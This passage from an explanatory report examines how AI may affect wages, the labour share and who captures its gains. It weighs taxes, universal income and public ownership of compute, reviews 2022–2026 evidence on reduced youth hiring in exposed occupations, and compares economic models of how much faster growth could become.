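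Workers still do far better in Bara's example than in Restrepo's, because people who do essential physical work get a fixed share of growing output. While that lasts, quadrupling compute doubles both output and pay. But all labour in the model is interchangeable, so a redundant accountant can become an electrician overnight. In reality, retraining may take years, and if millions of office workers retrain at once, the pay of existing electricians could fall at first.

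### Three groups of workers

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers by how their jobs relate to AI. Substitutes do work that AI can do, such as routine coding, translation or customer service. AI builders, such as machine-learning engineers, help to make AI but also have useful work elsewhere. Final-goods workers neither do work that AI can do nor help to make AI, and Jackson and Kanik include doctors, teachers and managers in this group.

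Employers can use AI instead of substitutes, so substitutes' pay falls with the price of AI. Final-goods workers keep a constant share of output, so their pay rises as fast as output. Builders' pay grows faster than output because AI companies need more builders and other firms must compete to keep theirs.

The paper's simplest case shows the size of the effect most clearly. It has three equal groups that matter equally to production, and only the builders can make AI. The table, derived from the paper's formulas, sets output to 100 at the point when firms first find AI worth using.

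| | When firms start using AI | When AI is three times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 110 |
| Substitutes' pay | 33 | 18 |
| Final-goods workers' pay | 33 | 37 |
| AI builders' pay | 33 | 55 |

Output has grown by 10%, but substitutes have lost 45% of their pay and builders have gained 65%. Retraining substitutes as builders doesn't narrow the gap between the two groups while firms are still replacing substitutes. Adding builders lowers their pay, which makes AI cheaper. Substitutes' pay then falls by the same proportion. Retraining still helps those who manage to change groups.

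If workers whom AI can replace can also help to make AI, for instance by checking its output, their pay eventually stops falling and begins to rise with the economy. But when Jackson and Kanik let AI help to produce AI, this recovery does not happen, because AI keeps replacing these workers inside the AI industry. This version is more relevant to the copying scenario, where one general system learns job after job.

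The model also keeps its groups of workers fixed, whereas a better system could move teachers or even AI builders into the group that AI can substitute for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI takes over work whose results can be measured, regardless of the skill involved, and that pay for that work falls towards the cost of compute. In its account, work that nobody can measure well earns more as the economy grows, but only until somebody finds a way to measure it.

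### Higher pay and a smaller share

AI can raise wages and still reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Whether the labour share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap human work for AI. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI work relative to human work leads employers to use about 2% more AI for each hour of human work.

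Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives two thresholds for the elasticity. As AI expands, the labour share falls if the elasticity is above 1, and wages rise if it is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. With α at 0.33, the second threshold is about 3.03, so AI raises wages but lowers the labour share when the elasticity is between 1 and 3.03.

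Two effects pull on wages. More AI makes each worker more productive, which raises pay, and it also does some of the work instead of them, which lowers it. For each 1% increase in AI, pay changes by

(1 − α)s − (1 − 1/σ)s percent

where σ is the elasticity and s is AI's share of what AI and labour earn together. Yango sets σ at 2 and s at 0.206, which makes the two effects 0.138 and 0.103. A 10% increase in AI then raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%. In an economy that produces $1,000 and pays $530 of it in wages, output rises by $13.80 and wages by just under $2. The labour share slips from 53% to about 52.5%.

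Yango calls an elasticity of 2 conservative, since most estimates for older kinds of capital are well below it. But those estimates mainly describe machines and buildings, which need people to operate or occupy them. A copy that does a bookkeeper's whole job doesn't need a bookkeeper, so the elasticity for that job could be extremely high. The figure for the whole economy might therefore start below 3 and rise above that as the copies learn more jobs, so wages could grow for years and then begin to fall.

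### Work that may stay human

Physical work is the largest area protected from AI competition, since by some measures people can do only about a third of US tasks remotely. That protection lasts as long as robots cost more than people. Price matters as much as ability. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen much faster than that, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the cost of installing cameras and adapting a workplace to them, such as a bakery, won't fall at the same rate.

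Some customers want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle audiences pay to see. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, lists the "relational sector" first among things that might stay scarce. In this sector, dealing with a person is part of what the customer buys. If people kept spending a tenth of their income on such work, the labour share could not fall much below a tenth, however much compute grew, and pay in these jobs would rise with everyone's income.

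Restrepo doubts that many jobs belong in this group. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch, and an AI therapist that is always available and never tires might win over most patients. Whether a machine can replace a worker depends on what the customer wants. Patients mainly want to get well, so a good enough machine can replace the doctor, but a machine that runs 100 metres in five seconds doesn't replace a sprinter. Care work, teaching and hospitality fall in between, and they employ far more people than sport does.

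Other jobs need someone a court can hold responsible. The law may require a named auditor to sign the accounts or a judge to pass sentence, even if a copy could do the work. Such rules protect the role more than the number of people employed in it. If ten accountants each prepared and signed their own clients' accounts, one might sign for all ten after checking the copies' work. That accountant may earn more than before because they carry more risk. AI companies could also offer to insure customers against mistakes, and where the law accepts insurance in place of a signature, customers would no longer need an accountant to sign.

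### Who gets the other $45?

A copy that does $50 worth of work for $5 leaves $45 an hour for somebody. Who gets it depends on who faces competition.

| Market | Price of the copy's hour | Who gets most of the $45 |
|---|---|---|
| One company has the only capable system | Just under $50 | The model's maker |
| Several makers compete, but chips are scarce | Up to $50 | Owners of chips, memory and power |
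| Makers compete, chips are plentiful, the employer has few rivals | About $5 | The employer |
| Makers compete, chips are plentiful, employers compete too | About $5 | Customers, through lower prices |

Late 2026 looked most like the second row. Several makers' best models were almost equally capable and customers could also run open-weight models, which limited what any maker could charge. Chips and memory, however, were in short supply. Jackson and Kanik similarly note that gains from AI go to the owners of the scarce inputs it needs, including energy, land and data.

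This could change in either direction. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which favours a few very large companies. If development becomes so expensive that only one of them can afford it, the first row applies. If chip production catches up with demand while several AI companies survive, the money goes to employers or customers. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, consider the extreme case where the price of intelligence approaches zero. All firms could then have brilliant ideas, so the profit would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out.

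In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopoly AI maker charges more and sells less than competing makers would. Firms therefore adopt AI more slowly, and pay falls less for workers AI can replace. But total output is also lower, and the people who build AI earn less. If the government redistributes income, every group of workers can be better off under competition, because there is more output to share.

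Lower prices help customers, but they don't fully make up for lost pay. Suppose a household spends half its income on things that copies can make cheaper and half on things they can't, such as rent and food. If its pay falls by 90% and the first group becomes free, it can afford only a fifth as much of the second as before.

Some people would also gain as owners. Barnett and two co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argue in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that living standards can soar while wages collapse, because people also have income from investments. Whether a particular person would be better off depends on how much they own. Someone who earns $50,000 and has $100,000 in a pension fund paying 5% gets $5,000 a year from it. If their wage falls to $5,000, the fund has to pay ten times as much to make up the loss. Someone without savings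 has no investment income to replace lost wages.

### Ways to share the gains

The most direct proposal is to tax the people who gain and pay those who lose. In the three-group example, a tax of about 27% on AI builders would restore substitutes' pay when AI is three times as productive, and would still leave builders with 40, up from 33. The rate needed peaks at just over 29%, then falls to 16% when AI is a hundred times as productive, because builders' pay keeps growing. Preserving substitutes' share of output instead would require a rate that rises from 33% to almost 50%. Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't change how much anyone works, but real AI engineers might move to a country with lower taxes.

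AI companies have suggested taxing AI companies or capital. Jackson and Kanik quote Amodei as saying that the answer will involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. They also quote OpenAI as calling for more tax on capital gains and corporate income. But AI companies may not have enough profit to tax when workers need the money. In one of the paper's simulations, even a monopolist's entire profit doesn't cover the losses of workers AI can substitute for until AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Under strong competition, AI companies have little profit to tax, and a chip manufacturer in another country may receive the money instead.

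A government could instead cap a monopolist's price at the competitive level. In the model, this raises output and leaves more to share, but it also makes AI cheaper, which further lowers the pay of workers it can substitute for unless the cap comes with transfers. A regulator would have to know what a copy costs to run, and a cap set too low could discourage the company from developing the next AI system. Jackson and Kanik leave the effect on development to future research.

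Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. A universal income would be small at first. Even if AI companies earned the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year that Li and Bye considered, and the United States could tax all of it, a 10% tax would provide only about $1,000 to $2,000 a year for each American adult. If output grew tenfold, 10% of it would equal the economy's entire current output. The early period would be difficult because many people may have lost pay while the gains are still modest. Korinek adds that existing tax systems depend on wages, so revenue could shrink just as more people need help.

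Public ownership of compute would avoid the need to tax profits that move across borders, but the state would have to buy chips while they are expensive, and chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. Countries without data centres would have nothing to distribute. Smith's limits on data centres would instead hold up pay by keeping compute scarce. They would also make existing chips more valuable, which would benefit their current owners.

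All these schemes need a government that is willing to keep paying. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and workers would have less leverage against them. A general strike can stop an economy today, but it would have little effect in Restrepo's automated economy. This is a reason to give people shares early, while the economy still depends on their work, because a parliament can cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. But people who have just lost most of their pay may have to sell their shares, and would then lose that protection.

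## Is AI already displacing workers?

By mid-2026 AI had probably begun to reduce hiring of young people for some office jobs, but the main studies found no economy-wide job losses. In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no such gap. French employers also hired fewer young people, but their workforces did not clearly shrink. In Canada, there is little sign in the data that AI caused the weak hiring.

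### Scoring jobs by exposure

Nobody keeps a record of the jobs lost to AI. A firm that stops recruiting junior bookkeepers doesn't have to say why, and the people it would have recruited never learn that they missed out on a job. Researchers therefore score each occupation by its exposure to AI. They compare hiring, headcount and pay in high- and low-scoring occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

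One widely used score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, as 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, so a job with four tasks rated 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 scores 0.625. Other scores use records of what people ask AI systems to do. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates how many requests to Claude concern each occupation, and whether people hand over the task or work on it with the model.

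If a task takes half the time, a firm may employ fewer people, or it may cut its price and sell more, so a high score doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. The task ratings date from GPT-4's time and may miss work that only the systems of 2026 can do. If AI reduces hiring for that work too, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

### What else changed in 2022

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Amazon attributed its job cuts to its earlier hiring, according to an opinion article in The Globe and Mail. Also in 2022, a tax change stopped US firms from deducting the full cost of software development at once. Remote work had spread, which may make employers less willing to hire beginners, and the pandemic had disrupted the education of people about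 to start work. In July 2025 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, also pointed to leaner staffing and a surplus of graduates.

The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of AI because exposed and unexposed jobs are so different. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. The comparison is largely between office workers and people who clean, lift or build, so anything that hurts graduates in particular can look like an effect of AI.

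### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

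Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

Employment in the whole age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people were out of work. A graduate who becomes a care assistant instead of a junior programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in less exposed ones. That graduate may be worse off, but is still employed. People aged 22 to 25 also made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed group. Even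 if AI caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, it would account for at most about 1.2% of employment at these firms.

The gap came from reduced hiring. The rate at which people left or lost their jobs fell in both groups, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs.

The best evidence that AI played a part is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to Claude. There was no such pattern in occupations where users mainly worked alongside it. The link between handing over tasks and falling employment also weakened steadily with age. Neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this combination.

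Education could account for more of the gap among young workers than interest rates or remote work could. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, that gap was 17.9 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left it at 17.8, and adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15.2, but adjusting for the share of graduates cut it to 9.1. With all three adjustments it was 8.0, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If they are right, adjusting for education removes some of AI's own effect. Otherwise, roughly half of the gap comes from something else that happened to educated workers.

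A return to normal after the pandemic can't explain the whole decline either. Exposed jobs for young people gained 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The losses had cancelled the earlier gain by about November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

The gap may be much smaller in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The survey's margin of error runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of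 the difference. Some young people whom ADP's mostly larger clients didn't hire may also have found similar work elsewhere.

### Fewer hires in France, weak evidence in Canada

French data show a similar fall in hiring. In an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and notes that jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

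Contract terminations also fell, so firms could hire far fewer people without shrinking. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally loses and replaces 100 people a year. If only 72 leave and the firm replaces them, hiring falls by 28% and the firm still has 1,000 employees. Part of the fall in hiring may therefore have happened because more people stayed in their jobs, not because of AI. That alone would not explain why hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI.

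Canadian evidence suggests a smaller role for AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) compared jobs more and less exposed to AI for Statistics Canada. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment generally grew regardless of exposure, according to a summary by redim.ca. Coding employment rose overall, but mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

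Another Statistics Canada study, from autumn 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported in MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Head Topics, November 2026). In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that AI does best, and a slowing economy explains part of the weakness.

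Even so, Bank of Canada research found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while people left or lost jobs at about the same rate in both. The risk increased after 2019, so some of the increase may predate ChatGPT. But France and the United States show the same combination of weak hiring and few extra departures.

### 1.5 million missing jobs

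In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main result, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), was that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019. The researchers attribute the gap of 1.5 million to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

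This figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. The missing jobs are 4.5% of the projected total. If the underlying annual growth rate of white-collar jobs fell by about two thirds of a percentage point after 2019, that would explain the whole gap. An ageing population or a change in immigration could cause a fall of that size. But a trend based only on 2010 to 2019, when employers were recovering from the financial crisis, would probably be steeper and make the gap larger.

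A simple count of jobs doesn't rely on a trend, but the result depends on the starting date. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, or roughly 2%, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so a general recession is an unlikely explanation. But April 2023 came soon after the pandemic hiring boom, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of that boom may have contributed to the fall.

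Job advertisements are some evidence that AI is involved. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while that share hardly changed across the broader economy. The drop is modest. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of postings, for example, their share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

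### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't seems more direct than scoring occupations. Bergeaud and colleagues also made this comparison and found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. In Canada, almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. A firm could report no change even if it would have hired more people without AI.

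An older US study, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), did find a difference by seniority. According to AI World, it used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted firms as AI adopters if they advertised for staff to introduce AI. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. This fits the ADP results, but early 2023 seems too soon after ChatGPT's release for firms to have reorganised their work around it.

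Firms also choose whether to adopt AI. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire more people because it has money, while a struggling one may buy them to cut costs. If an adopter takes customers from its rivals, its headcount can rise while the industry's falls. The French comparison covers generative AI in general, including firms whose staff mainly use a chatbot, so it can't show what happens when a firm gives whole jobs to agents.

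The studies differ in what they could detect:

| Study | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Changes in one age group within months | Jobs at small and new firms, and changes in bonuses |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Changes in hiring that total headcount conceals | Small differences in headcount, and jobs lost at AI users' rivals |
| Mehdi and Frenette | A broad fall in employment in exposed jobs | A fall in hiring offset by fewer departures |
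| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | A shortfall across all white-collar work | Whether AI or something else caused it |

None of these designs could reliably detect AI replacing a fraction of 1% of all workers, but once the data arrived, any of them would very likely detect a 10% loss of experienced office staff within a year.

### Early signs of large-scale displacement

These results are weak evidence about a future with far more copies. Anthropic's coding agent became popular only in November 2025, so the ADP records cover about seven months of widespread use. Capacity to run agents was also growing fast, and most employers had barely begun to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury's DG Trésor, also concluded that the period was too short, and adoption too modest, for studies to determine AI's total effect on employment.

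The results suggest that displacement lags well behind AI's performance in tests. GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on OpenAI's set of office tasks by early 2026, yet in June 2026 the ADP firms employed about 10% more people aged 35 to 49 in jobs exposed to AI than in November 2022. More copies of an AI system will not put many people out of work until firms reorganise around them.

Displacement through reduced hiring is also slow. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, headcount takes six to seven years to halve. For the scenario to happen within a few years, employers would have to dismiss staff.

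Cuts among experienced staff would therefore be an important sign of displacement, and they would be harder to blame on pandemic schooling or a shortage of openings for beginners. There are early hints of such cuts. Research on unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, suggests that layoffs have been higher among exposed workers with degrees. DG Trésor reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT. But in the ADP data, departures had not risen by June 2026.

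Falling pay should show up first in freelance rates and offers to new employees, because employers rarely cut the wages of people they already employ. Average pay can be misleading because it can rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, if a firm has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, and five juniors leave without being replaced, average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000. ADP's figures for newly hired young people avoid most of this problem, and they show no clear link between exposure to AI and starting pay. Pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed at the same firm in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not specific to the young. The figures cover only base pay, so a cut in bonuses wouldn't show up in them. Steady pay also doesn't prove that workers are safe, because in Restrepo's model it can come just before a sudden drop.

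The clearest sign that AI is displacing workers would be output rising while headcount falls across a whole industry. In an ordinary slump, both fall. If insurers settled 10% more claims with 20% fewer staff, each remaining employee would be handling 37.5% more claims, which would be very hard to explain by weak demand. Researchers would have to include contractors and overseas offices in the headcount, because outsourcing can produce the same figures.

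In early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains, according to a Banque de France survey (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

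## How much faster could the economy grow?

If AI could do every kind of work, including running factories and making chips, several economic models allow growth of 20 to 30% a year or more, compared with about 3% a year for the world economy recently. If AI could do only cognitive tasks, growth might still be fast for some years, but physical work would limit how far output could rise. By November 2026, little of this growth had appeared in the statistics. The United States was spending about 2.5% of its GDP on data centres and the equipment inside them, but the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

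### A workforce that doubles every year

The argument for very fast growth starts with labour, which limits output. A country can build offices and buy machines, but it needs people to use them, and it can't double its population in a year. A company can double its computing power that quickly. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If a copy of an AI system could fully replace a worker, the workforce would grow as fast as the stock of chips. Researchers often call growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years.

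In 2025, OpenAI's chips could stand in for 7 million workers. Even if the chips had been able to do any job, that would have been far too few to cause this, because the world has a few billion workers. But nine doublings would turn 7 million into about 3.5 billion, and chip capacity has recently been doubling in less than a year.

### Training once and running many copies

Doubling the number of human workers and their tools would roughly double output. Epoch AI argues that doubling compute could more than double it. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better one, and it pays for the training only once, however many copies it runs.

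Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the output. Epoch makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

where g(T) is what the model produces per unit of inference compute. The second is that training and inference can stand in for each other. A developer can train a small model for longer, so that it gives good answers cheaply, or let a less trained model reason at length and make several attempts. If the developer divides training compute by x, output stays the same as long as inference compute rises by a factor of x^c:

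f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so we can choose x = T:

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c. Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. With c = 1, doubling the compute used for either training or inference doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. With c = 0.5, doubling both gives 2.8 times as much output.

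The trade-off between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Past some point, more training no longer improves the work, and generating a token always requires some minimum amount of computation. The first assumption is also too generous when copies share a job. For example, sixteen copies working on a compiler kept overwriting each other's fixes.

Epoch also leaves out changes in prices. If copies produce four times as many translations and the price of a translation falls by three quarters, their total value stays the same. Making the extra chips also takes factories, memory and electricity.

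### If AI could make chips

Epoch's essay also describes a toy economy in which AI makes the chips. K is the stock of chips, and a share q of them trains models while the rest make more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

More chips lead to better models, which produce chips more quickly. In Epoch's example, half the chips are used for training, c is 1, and K and T both start at 1. If we treat one unit of time as a year, the equations imply that the stock of chips first doubles after about 12.6 months. The next doubling takes 7.8 months, and the one after that takes 5.2 months. The stock becomes infinite after a little over three years.

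Real output can't become infinite, so something outside the equations would have to stop this growth. In the toy economy, chips never wear out, all output goes into making more of them, and production needs no copper, land or power stations. The example still shows why the ability to make chips matters so much, since a system that can only design them has to wait for people to build the factory.

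### A ceiling on output

Suppose an architect's drawings became free and instant. Houses would be somewhat cheaper, but builders would still have to lay the bricks. Economists describe this with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. If cognitive work C and physical work P each make up half of the economy, output is

Y = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

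where σ is the elasticity, here a measure of how easily more cognitive work can make up for a lack of physical work. C, P and Y all start at 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent on C is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as cognitive work grows. If cognitive work becomes unlimited and physical work stays the same, output approaches

Y = (½)^(σ/(σ−1)) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this ceiling is 2, so unlimited cognitive work doubles output. With an elasticity of 0.2, it is 2^0.25, or 1.19, a gain of 19%. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in cognitive work. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1.82 times its original level, and at 0.2, twice as much raises it to 1.17 times.

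Even if there is a limit to how far AI can raise output, the economy could grow quickly until it reaches that limit. An economy that doubles in ten years grows by about 7% a year, faster than the US economy grew in any year of the 1990s boom. Growth then slows once the economy reaches the limit. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of technology to the light bulb, which left output per hour permanently higher but did not keep raising it.

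The amount of physical work could also grow, because office workers who lose their jobs to AI could move into it. If it doubled, both ceilings would double, to about 4 and 2.4.

The right elasticity is very uncertain. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes Matthew Barnett's estimate of what would happen if the workforce for remote tasks, about a third of the total, grew a thousandfold. Output would rise 1.5 to 3 times with an elasticity of 0.5, and 300 times with an elasticity of 10. Barnett took the higher elasticity from the pandemic, when many firms moved work online. But the pandemic mainly showed that people could do the same office tasks from home, which is poor evidence that many more remote workers could make up for a shortage of roofers.

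### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea goes back to a theory named after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's case. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric power, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

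Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones also calculates that with an elasticity of 0.2, replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by at most 19%.

The same formula works for any share s of the economy. If AI supplies that share in unlimited amounts and everything else stays the same, output can rise to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

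| Share of the economy AI can supply without limit | Ceiling at σ = 0.2 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 10 | 32 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 100 | 1,000 |

At Jones's elasticity, AI could take over 90% of the economy without doubling output, which is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. At an elasticity of 0.6, automating the same 90% could raise output 32-fold.

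Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

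They then simulated the future, with automation also speeding up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, simulated incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth in this faster case reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor
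 expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is shaky. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in which years. Past machines also took over one task at a time, and someone had to invent each one. A general system that can learn one job after another could automate the weak links much faster, at least where the work isn't physical.

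### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model includes both the growing AI workforce and the bottlenecks. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and AI software more efficient. Some chips train AI models, and better AI models can do a larger share of tasks. The other chips run digital workers, which produce output alongside people and ordinary capital. Part of that output then pays for more chips.

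GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50 to 70%. The table helps explain this. With an elasticity of 0.6, automating 30% of the economy allows output to rise by 71%, enough for about three years of growth at 20%. By then AI can do more tasks, so the limit on output is higher.

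Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version that assumed AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

Some of the model's results are plainly wrong. The default version predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho thought extremely unlikely. It also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. One likely reason is that the model assumes AI can replace any kind of labour without a body, though Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that real AI would need robots for much of this work. On the other hand, the model leaves out progress in technologies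 other than AI, which would make growth faster.

Most forecasters expect far less growth than GATE produces. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts put US growth at around 4% a year even if AI soon surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So although forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities, they haven't necessarily underestimated its effect on growth.

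### How quickly firms adopt AI

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, separates what AI can do from how much people use it, because an unused system adds nothing to output. Its three scenarios for the United States in 2030 use an elasticity of 0.5.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
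| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people do with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. Adoption matters as much as ability in this model. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for only a fifth of that work, it would do 10% of all work, less than in the substantial scenario. Growth also depends on how fast the economy can add equipment. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but only 21% higher if capital expands more slowly.

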